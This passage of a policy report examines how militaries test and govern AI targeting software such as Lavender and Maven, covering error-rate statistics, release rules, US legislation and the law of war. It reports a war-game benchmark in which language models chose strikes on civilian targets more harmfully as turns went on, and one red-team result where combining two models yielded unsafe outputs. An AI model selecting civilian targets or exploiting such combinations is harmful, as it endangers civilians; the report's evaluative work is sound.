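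Participants also knew less about the machine than a well-informed officer would. The Australian cadets knew that the labels could be wrong, but not how often. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes an experiment in which people used software to find troops in satellite data. The software was right 67 or 84 percent of the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this. An officer who knows that 10 percent of a list is wrong might check each name more carefully, or might decide that 90 percent is good enough and stop checking. These experiments do not show which is more likely, though one of Abraham's sources described the second response.

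Other differences could make officers in real operations more or less careful than participants in experiments. Officers may be more careful when real lives are at stake, and the Israeli participants' reluctance when many civilians were at risk supports this. But those participants were answering questions about hypothetical strikes, while the officers who used Lavender were under far greater pressure. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a cadet who rejected the machine's advice did not have to explain the decision to a commander.

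The comparisons within each experiment are therefore more useful than the percentages. A second look at independent evidence will probably help in combat too, and haste will probably make it less effective. But the cadets' 8.3 percent is not a reliable estimate of a targeting cell's error rate, because the reviewers, software and pressure there are different.

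## Tests and release rules before a system is used

A force cannot learn from the experiments how many errors its own officers would miss with its own software, so it has to test this itself, preferably before the software reaches a targeting cell. A full release process would have eight steps. Staff would state what the software is for, set limits on its errors, test it against human analysts, and test officers working with it at wartime speed. They would then release it in stages, log the results, decide in advance what would make them withdraw it, and retest every new version. US forces already do parts of this, but the best-known American rule on releasing military AI does not cover software that only recommends targets.

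### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

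The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. The same image-recognition model would therefore need a senior review in a drone that picks its own targets, but not in Maven, where an officer approves or rejects its suggestions, even if the officer took only a few seconds to decide.

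Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to require one named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, operator review of every such target at each stage, readable logs of how the system reached its output, and a legal review of the software. Naming one person would have helped at Minab, where it is still unclear who considered the warning on the school's record. Requiring a review at every stage might achieve less, because a senior officer already had to approve that record and could do so without newer information.

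Officials are considering changes to the directive, though apparently with weapons in mind. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, his examples were underwater mine hunting and missile interceptors in space.

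Decision-support software has its own testing rule, Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon's operational testing office issued in 2024. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes how testers examine the AI model alone, then the larger system that contains it, and finally the system with real users operating it. The evidence goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for particular uses. Because the manual is a departmental rule and not a law, the Barrier Removal Board can presumably waive parts of it.

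### Permitted use and error limits

A unit that wants software to flag missile launchers in satellite images should first write down the permitted use, for example daytime images of open desert, with analysts checking every flag. Using the software to flag buildings, or to work in snow, would need another test. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staff may use such software. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds each car is designed for.

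*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends adapting this method for war, but says it will be harder. Road conditions are fairly easy to list in advance, while an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed.

Programme managers and commanders now decide these uses case by case. The main obstacle to changing this is that platforms such as Maven are useful because people can adapt them to new jobs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that many units are buying and trying out decision-support software on their own, which speeds up innovation but makes coordination and control harder. A written statement should also list what the software does not do. Some staff at Central Command thought Maven would flag outdated intelligence, and a one-page statement could have corrected them before the war.

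The unit then sets a limit for each kind of error, based on how much harm that error would do. It should set these limits before the test, because people who have seen a result are tempted to decide that it is good enough. The published account of Lavender's sample check gives the result but no limit that the result had to meet.

A force should base its error limit for the software on the error rate it will accept in strikes. For example, it might accept at most 1 wrong target in 100 after review. If its reviewers catch half of the software's errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of its correct flags, at most about 1.9 percent of the software's flags can be wrong, by the review formula in the previous section. If the reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the limit falls to about 1.1 percent. The force also needs a limit on missed launchers, or the makers could meet the error limit by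 flagging almost nothing.

Each US military service decides for itself what counts as enough evidence. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, found no joint standard for acceptable risk, sample sizes or valid test methods. One service's testers therefore have no obligation even to read another's results for a similar system. Politics is probably an obstacle too, because if an official writes down that 1 percent of targets may be wrong, the document will look terrible after a bad strike.

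### How many trials prove a low error rate

If the software makes no mistakes in a test, its true error rate may still be above zero. Let *p* be the true rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

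The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when *p* is small. After 30 error-free trials, the true error rate could still be 10 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 error-free trials, and more if any errors occur.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 1% | 300 | 474 | 630 |
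| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the permitted errors in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, they will pass some bad systems. A small test will also fail many good ones. If the limit is 1 percent, software with a true error rate of half that, 0.5 percent, would get through 300 trials without an error only 22 percent of the time. A supplier confident in its product should therefore want a larger test that allows a few errors.

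The trials must also match the error being measured. To show that fewer than 1 percent of flags are wrong, testers need about 300 flags, which might require many thousands of images. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 percent of launchers, they need about 300 real launchers, and an enemy may not have that many in the open. To show that the invented system in the first section meets the false positive rate it needed, 0.3 percent, they would have to test it on about 1,000 civilians without a false alarm.

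The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. Frames from the same video are not, because software that recognises a truck in one frame will usually recognise it in the next. In the worst case, 300 frames from 30 videos count as only 30 trials, and a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below 10 percent.

### Testing software and officers

A test on the developer's own images can be misleading, so the next step is to test the system on operational data and give human analysts the same images. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did this with Maven, which scored 60 percent against the analysts' 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry write that this is still the most recent public comparison. Manual 5000.101 requires the government's test data to be independent of the data the contractor used for training.

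The Pentagon relies heavily on suppliers' benchmarks. It often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts did not secure the rights. Data can also be hard to share between services. Courtney explains that if the Army labels its images differently from the Navy, Army testers must reformat their data before checking a Navy model.

Even a good software test leaves out the people who use the system. The 18th Airborne Corps aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Tests should have officers use the software at the pace their unit plans for war, including at the end of a long shift.

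Planted errors would make such a test informative. Suppose an exercise includes 2,000 recommendations, 40 of which the testers know to be wrong, and the officers do not know how many are wrong. If the officers catch 30 of the 40, their detection rate is 75 percent, give or take 13 points. The testers also count how many correct recommendations the officers reject. Errors in this exercise are as rare as they might be in war, unlike in the West Point experiment. Testers should include outdated records as well as mislabelled images, because checking recent images of launchers does not prepare an officer to notice a school wrongly listed as a naval facility.

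The Pentagon's operational testing office and the services' own testers are the natural choice to run these exercises, but the testing office has lost about half its civilian posts, as an earlier section described. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Responsible AI Office, which the Pentagon created to develop its AI assurance processes, began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. They conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs.

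### A test of language models on targeting law

Language models need tests of judgement as well as recognition, because staff may ask them to suggest what to attack. In one such test, from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a single model controlled six invented countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

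Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models. Each civilian and dual-use target had an assigned casualty figure averaged from three real incidents, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The share of strikes in the table is calculated from the averages beside it.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
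| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Civilian targets as share of these strikes | 17% | 8% | 6% |
| Assigned casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Assigned casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models chose to attack civilian targets, and their strikes became more harmful as the conflict went on. A test with only one question per model would have missed that increase. The choice of model mattered more than the scenario's setting (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East), although only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes.

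The results are weak evidence about how a targeting cell would behave. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall did not test human officers in the same scenario. The models were off-the-shelf versions without military training, and their makers have since released much more capable ones. Thirty simulations are also too few to clear a model for use, because a model that never attacked a civilian target in them could still do so in 10 percent of a larger set.

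The benchmark would still be useful as one part of a release test, because testers could run it on every new model before anyone connected the model to real data. But it only measures whether a model will choose a target identified as civilian. A model with a perfect score could still fail to recognize a civilian target, so it could still have recommended the building in Minab, which was recorded as a naval facility.

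### When a test result stops applying

A clean test supports a claim about one version of the software in the conditions tested. Suppose the launcher software passes 300 trials in the desert, and the unit then uses it in a region where a fifth of the images show snow. If the error rate in snow is 30 percent, the overall rate could be as high as 6.8 percent, even though the test result was correct. More desert trials would not reveal this. Testers need separate trials for each condition that might matter, which is a good reason to keep the permitted use narrow.

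A new software version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old version handled well. Testers can quickly run both versions on the same stored images and look at every difference. But if developers see these images repeatedly, they will start to fit the software to them, perhaps without meaning to. Testers therefore have to keep some images secret and replace them regularly.

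AI agents make this worse, because they carry out long tasks with many steps and can change even when no new version is released. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. The network's agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, and agents weaken all eight. Two of these assumptions are directly relevant to the 3/*n* rule.

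One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. An agent's early choices affect what it does next, so a small difference can lead to a completely different plan. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61 percent of the time. Testers who scored single steps would greatly overestimate how often the agent completes the whole task correctly.

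The other assumption is that a test result stays valid until somebody formally changes the system. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea while officers change shifts. It passes on its own earlier guesses along with sensor observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. The agent now behaves differently from the one testers examined, but its version number is the same, so nobody retests it.

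A system built from safe parts is not necessarily safe. In one cited experiment, attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked separately. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and not a military system, but testing each model alone would have missed the risk.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims about agents: that an agent works in a defined role, that its steps and final answer are sound, that a separate program blocks forbidden actions, and that its results vary within known limits. A force could also keep a frozen copy of the agent it tested, give that copy and the agent in use the same sample of live tasks, and check whether their answers diverge over time.

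Their conclusions come from published documents and the known properties of agents, not from trials in a headquarters. Many of the methods they recommend are new and untried in command and control. They leave out ordinary image recognition, so the findings apply much more to Agent Network than to Maven's tank detector. They did not assess whether officers can supervise agents, although the Pentagon's promises depend heavily on human oversight.

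### Staged release, logs and withdrawal

Software that passes its tests should be introduced in stages before its output reaches the officer who approves strikes. The unit can first run it without showing anyone the output, then have analysts check every flag, and only later let it affect which targets reach a commander. The 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven in roughly this way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Corps' first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and Maven became central to its targeting only by 2022. They recommend placing evaluation specialists at each combatant command to support such work.

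The obstacle is the pressure to deploy new models within 30 days, which Courtney proposes to reduce with three speeds of approval. Office tools such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Intelligence aids and logistics software would get a 15-day review that relied on tests another service had already done. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case. The proposal is sensible, but the middle category is too broad. A program that summarises intercepted calls or updates target records counts as an intelligence aid, and a mistake in a target record contributed to the strike on the school.

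After release, the unit should log every recommendation, what the officer did with it, the reason for any rejection, and what later evidence showed. Manual 5000.101 already requires programme managers to have a way to detect and respond to declining performance. But Courtney found that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered concentrate on new systems, not on older ones that may be getting worse. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

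A unit cannot work out a system's error rate from a log of failures alone. Ten known errors are alarming if they came from 200 recommendations and much less so if they came from 100,000. The unit also has to count the correct recommendations, or at least check a random sample.

Such a sample can also trigger withdrawal. Suppose the limit is 5 percent wrong flags, and analysts check 100 random flags every week. The unit decides in advance to suspend the software if 10 or more are wrong. If the true rate is still 5 percent, the check will trigger a suspension by chance in about 3 percent of weeks. If the rate has risen to 15 percent, each weekly check has about a 94 percent chance of triggering one. At 15 minutes a flag, the check takes 25 hours of work a week.

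Withdrawal now depends mostly on operators noticing a problem and switching an algorithm off. A written trigger for withdrawal needs someone with the authority to enforce it, preferably someone whom commanders do not judge by the number of targets produced. Otherwise commanders can override it, as they overrode the warnings on outdated Iranian records. Richard and colleagues want every test result to have an expiry condition and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, but they say nobody yet knows how much change in an agent's behaviour should require a retest.

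The unit also needs a way to work without the software. A cell that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 no longer has the staff to return to the old method, even for a week. A commander who must choose between a faulty system and no targets will probably keep the faulty system.

### The bodies Congress ordered

Congress tried to fill some of these gaps in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to form a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the team is due by 1 June 2026, the framework by 1 June 2027, and an assessment of every major AI system by 1 January 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030.

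The act also orders a task force on sandboxes, isolated computing environments for AI experiments. A third body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, had to be established by 1 April 2026 and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had established none of the three and missed the deadline for each.

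Even if the Pentagon forms the assessment team, the law has several weaknesses. The Chief Digital and AI Officer heads the team, but the same officer's staff must also arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days. The team must include many listed offices, but the operational testing office is not among them. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven, which had 20,000 active users by 2025, meets that threshold, but a specialised program for a cell of 20 people could escape assessment regardless of how many targets it proposed. The law does not say what happens to a system that does badly. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each task, so it does not have to give a briefing on a task it hasn't finished.

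The 2027 defence act may add more requirements, but Congress has not finished it. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would turn Directive 3000.09's review process into law, set testing criteria, and require systems to record how they selected targets. The Arms Control Association reports that the operational testing office would have to check that covered systems work against an enemy who adapts. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. How much these measures would help with decision-support software depends on which systems the final text covers.

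The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's earlier report, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, describes another provision, a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models. The incident-reporting programme has a fair chance of staying in the final bill because both chambers want incident records.

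On 14 July the Senate failed to begin debate on its bill. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to add measures to the act. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

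### Anthropic's limits on Claude

A supplier can also refuse to provide its model for certain uses. The US military used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in Iran, but Anthropic insisted on limiting its use for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons.

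The Pentagon held that the government alone should decide which lawful uses are appropriate. Courtney notes that Hegseth had already told officials, in a January memorandum, to write "any lawful use" into future AI contracts. After the dispute, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 1 May it increased from one to eight the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry add that President Trump, in a June memorandum, ordered an end to contracts with companies that restrict how the department uses their technology. By August, suppliers therefore had a strong incentive to set fewer conditions.

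There are good reasons not to leave such decisions to a company. Voters did not choose its executives, it could change its terms during a war, and it may never see its product's classified results. Kane and Chaudhry agree that letting private companies make core policy decisions is problematic, but they argue that the Pentagon weakened its case by claiming to be the sole judge while lacking the means to check what suppliers deliver. A developer often knows more about its model's faults than the customer, and insisting on "any lawful use" does not address a claim that the model will make too many mistakes.

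The dispute had little to do with the errors in most of the cases described so far, because Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that attack without a person's decision, and a person approves the strikes that Maven recommends. A more useful contract for decision support would require the supplier to state which uses it has tested and what error rates it found. It would also give the government the right to test the model itself and let the supplier learn about failures in service.

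### Which steps a force can shorten in war

The strongest objection to these requirements is that an enemy will not wait for testing to finish. Testing does take time, but much of the present delay comes from the slow approval of software for military networks, described in an earlier section. In a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no Pentagon decision-maker reported an approval in under six months. That approval process assesses whether the software endangers the network, not whether it can recognise a launcher.

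Kane and Chaudhry would give frequently updated models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously, but still require a separate, independent test of what each model can do. This approach seems right. Services could also accept each other's test results, and units could collect and label test images in peacetime. Running a new version on those images would then take minutes, and the permitted use and error limits would fit on one page.

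Running fewer trials weakens the claim, however urgent the war is. A force that runs 30 trials instead of 300 has ruled out an error rate of 10 percent, not 1 percent. But 300 trials need not take long. If analysts spend 15 minutes checking each flag, ten people can finish the 75 hours of work in less than a day. The exercise with officers is also hard to shorten, because they have to work long enough to become tired and bored. A force could run it in a single night, but could not replace it with tests of the software alone.

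If even a day is too long, the unit can restrict how it uses the system instead of skipping the test. Analysts check every flag against independent evidence before anyone acts on it, and each check counts as a trial. Once they have checked 300 flags without finding an error, the unit has the evidence that testing beforehand would have provided. This works for launchers in open desert, where analysts can look again with another sensor, but it works badly when the only other evidence is the same old database.

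Sometimes a commander may reasonably use untested software, for instance if missiles are already on the way and the alternative is no warning at all. The United States was not in that position before it attacked Iran, since it chose the date. A quick test cannot rule out errors as rare as one in 1,000, because that would take 3,000 trials without an error, or 75 ten-hour days of work for one analyst. A force therefore still has to check individual targets after the software has passed.

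## The law of war and known error rates

The law of war does not set a percentage of wrong targets that a force may accept. It requires people to judge each target on the evidence they have or could reasonably obtain, and a target list's error rate is only part of that evidence. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but much of it also applies to them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

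### What the Protocol requires

| Rule | Articles | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives |
| Doubt | 50, 52 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use |
| Indiscriminate attacks | 51 | Do not launch an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, or use a method that cannot be |
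| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Do not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
| Verification | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective |
| New weapons | 36 | Determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |

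Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC also regards members of an armed group as lawful targets while their continuous function is to fight, and the United States and Israel define membership more broadly. Under either definition, a civil defence worker employed by a Hamas-run ministry is a civilian. Lavender's 90 percent accuracy rate reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, so the share of lawful targets on its list may have been lower.

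The Protocol does not define how much doubt is enough to protect someone. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. The ICRC wrote in its 1987 commentary that commanders should seek more information even if the doubt is slight. The two positions are compatible, because a commander can respond to slight doubt by seeking more information and then not attack if substantial doubt remains.

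It is hard to argue that a list with a 10 percent error rate is itself an indiscriminate method, because an air force can still aim a bomb at a particular person in a particular house. The error lies in the belief about who the person is, which the duty to verify addresses more directly. For the same reason, comparing the list to a missile that misses one time in ten is misleading. The people whom a stray missile hits are incidental victims, and the commander had to weigh the risk to them in advance. When the list is wrong, the force hits the person it aimed at, who is a civilian.

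States disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software, which is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. A good argument for including it is that a rule such as "attack anyone above this score after a 20-second check" is a method of warfare, even if the program itself is not classed as a weapon. Because the review must determine whether use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", a reviewer could approve a list produced by the software as a source of leads but forbid its use as the only basis for an attack.

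### Which rules bind the United States and Israel

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both accept distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack as customary law. The Protocol mostly does not cover wars against armed groups such as Hamas, but these customary rules do. States disagree about whether the duty to review new weapons is also customary. The Pentagon has required such reviews under its own rules since 1974.

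The biggest American disagreement was over what to do when a target might be civilian. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status, though it forbade attacks based on hypothetical or speculative ideas about a target's status. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

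This is closer to the Protocol's wording but not identical to it. A commander could argue that a list that is 90 percent accurate "indicates" that a person on it is a military objective, whereas the Protocol's wording draws attention to the 10 percent who are listed wrongly. The difference matters less than it seems, because the United States also accepts the duty to take feasible precautions. Under either text, a commander who could easily have checked further would struggle to defend relying on the list alone.

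In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities, placed a heavy burden of proof on the army, and called for careful verification in cases of doubt. It also required an independent investigation after such an attack. The court was interpreting customary law, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that the army may verify each person less carefully when its list has 37,000 names. A government lawyer might still argue that the judgment doesn't fully apply to a large war, because it concerned killings that the army planned one at a time.

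### What a 90 percent list proves about one person

A rate for the whole list does not settle how certain an officer can be about each person. Suppose an analyst learns that someone on a 90 percent list works for the civil defence service. In this invented example, 2 percent of the real fighters on the list have such a job, compared with 40 percent of the people on it by mistake. The probability that this person is a fighter is then

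$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.40} = 0.31$$

One fact has reduced it from 90 to 31 percent. Other evidence, such as a recording of the person planning an attack, could raise it to nearly 100 percent.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the legal standard in its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after "making reasonable use of the information available". That information includes a known error rate and a personnel file that an analyst could open in a minute.

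The case is harder when the force has only the software's score for a person and cannot learn more. Some lawyers would say that a 90 percent chance supports a reasonable belief, since commanders have always acted on informants and intercepted calls that could be wrong. Others would say that a known one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian is the kind of doubt the presumption is meant for. The treaty text does not settle the question. However, this case is rarer than the debate suggests, because a force that can track someone to a family home can usually learn more about them.

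### When there is little time

Urgency changes which precautions are feasible. A treaty on mines and booby traps that both the United States and Israel have joined defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking account of all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. States commonly read "feasible" the same way in other rules. A commander may have time only to check one more sensor if a launcher is about to fire at a city, but an analyst can spend half an hour reading the file on a junior militant who is asleep at home and will be there tomorrow.

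But the word "feasible" limits only the duty to check, not the ban on attacking civilians. Under the Protocol, a commander who has no time to resolve a serious doubt about whether someone is a civilian must still treat that person as one. Britain's declaration adds that this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect friendly troops. That exception could cover a suspected suicide bomber approaching a checkpoint, but hardly a suspected militant at home with a family.

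Time pressure is harder to judge when a force creates it for itself. An officer with 1,000 targets to approve by morning may do everything possible in the time available. But Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, including the people who set the deadline. It also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. The planners of the first day of the Iran war chose its date and the number of targets, so they cannot rely on a shortage of time as fully as an officer facing a surprise attack could.

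Commanders must decide where to assign a limited number of analysts, and courts are reluctant to second-guess such decisions. But while it can be defensible to check missile launchers before fixed sites, that order does not require anyone to attack the sites left unchecked.

### Why proportionality cannot replace verification

The proportionality rule does not allow a commander to justify killing 10 people by mistake on the grounds that 90 fighters also died. The rule concerns incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians near a military objective, so it applies only once the attacker has such an objective. A wrongly identified person is the target, and killing that person brings no military advantage to weigh against the loss. The Protocol therefore lists verification and proportionality as separate duties, and a commander has to comply with both.

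A wrong identification can also make the proportionality estimate wrong. According to an analysis of Minab on the law site Just Security, an officer who believed the building was an empty military facility might have expected little harm to civilians. The strike would then have appeared proportionate, and greater confidence in the wrong record would have made it look safer.

The known error rate affects proportionality in one respect. If a tenth of the people on a target list are not fighters, a commander who assumes every strike will bring its full military advantage overestimates the benefit, while the risk to families and neighbours stays the same.

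Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, argues that a limit set in advance, such as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, cannot satisfy the proportionality rule. The rule requires an army to compare the expected civilian harm with the advantage of the particular attack. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also cites an experiment in which legal and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. That disagreement makes it difficult to prove that any one strike was disproportionate, but it does not make a fixed limit lawful, because the army still has to judge each attack.

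### A lead or an order

The legal case for such a list is strongest when the list is used only as a source of leads. No rule forbids a force from investigating tips that are right 90 percent of the time, or even 10 percent. The IDF says it uses software this way. Software can even help a force comply with the law, because commanders must consider the information available to them, and no team of analysts can read everything a modern army collects.

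This defence depends on checks that could reveal the error. Confirming that a target is male, or rereading the same outdated record, seldom reveals it.

Abraham's sources described officers treating Lavender's output as an order, without looking at the raw intelligence. If that is accurate, the case against this use is strong, because the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and told staff who could have read the files that they did not need to. It is hard to see how this meets a duty to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. The sample check was honest, but that does not help the army's case much, because commanders learned from it only how many names were wrong, not which ones.

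The need for speed is a poor justification for skipping the file on a low-ranking member whom the officers themselves considered unimportant. A defender could argue that reviewing every name in depth would have let many real fighters escape or kill Israeli soldiers, and that would justify shorter checks for people who posed an immediate danger.

Andersin does not call Lavender unlawful, partly because outsiders cannot verify how the army used it. But Andersin finds serious legal concerns if the reported checks took place even occasionally, because they established a person's sex instead of their legal status. Andersin also judges that bombing a whole family at home, without first establishing whether each member was taking part in hostilities, was unlikely to comply with distinction, proportionality or precautions. This is slightly overstated, because distinction requires the intended target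 to be lawful, while harm to the rest of the family would be assessed under proportionality and precautions.

Much of Andersin's analysis concerns facial recognition, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. An army that has this technology might even have to use it, because the law requires armies to do everything feasible to verify a target. But a correct match establishes only who someone is, and an officer must still decide whether the law allows an attack on that person. Andersin also argues that the duty of constant care may require developers to obtain representative training data. A 2021 assessment quoted in the article found that the Israeli army lacked data to train its algorithms on "what is not a target". A system trained on few examples of civilians is likely to mistake some civilians for fighters, so anyone who knew of the gap had a reason to insist on more human checks.

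Two of Andersin's figures need care, though the legal argument does not depend on either. The figure of 3,700 people unlawfully targeted assumes, as Andersin acknowledges, that the army attacked everyone on the list. Andersin also calculates that a false positive rate of 0.1 percent among 200,000 people would mean 2,000 mistakes, but the correct number is 200.

The article recommends slowing decisions down and restricting such systems in places with many civilians. However, it does not establish how long a review must take, and the law does not set a number of minutes. The law also does not specify how much a commander must know about a system's error rates or causes of failure. This gap matters because a commander who does not understand what a 90 percent rate measures may sincerely believe that an inadequate check is enough.

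The ICRC takes a similar position on decision-support systems in general. It accepts that they can help commanders but says people must make the legal decisions. In its view, relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy" the obligation to assess all available sources. It wants users to have time to think and to be able to understand an output, challenge it, and compare it with another source. It does not propose a maximum error rate. By this standard, a list that is 60 percent accurate could be acceptable at the start of a proper investigation, and even one that is 99 percent accurate could be unacceptable as the only evidence.

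### The UN findings on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the strike on the school in Minab had violated the duties of distinction and precaution. The mission, a group of independent experts set up by the Human Rights Council in 2022, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which the US military denies carrying out.

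According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission used satellite images, photographs, videos, expert advice and interviews with 73 people. It found that the school was the intended point of impact. It considered the building clearly identifiable as a school and said that the failure to update the target database and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence".

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* also reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The US officials' accounts described earlier concern an outdated record instead, but both could be true. A commander's presence would have given US forces a reason to attack that person, but they would still have had to verify the building's use and weigh the deaths of everyone else inside.

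The mission's most important finding was that the United States struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about that risk. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission also pointed to statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. These statements may help explain the atmosphere in which officers worked, but they are weak evidence of what the person who approved this building as a target knew. The overridden warnings that CNN reported would be stronger evidence, especially if an officer had considered the Minab warning individually.

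The US government rejected the findings without answering them in detail. The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and argued that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, and the Pentagon said only that its own investigation was continuing. The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information, which doesn't prove the allegation but left the mission without the best evidence about who knew what.

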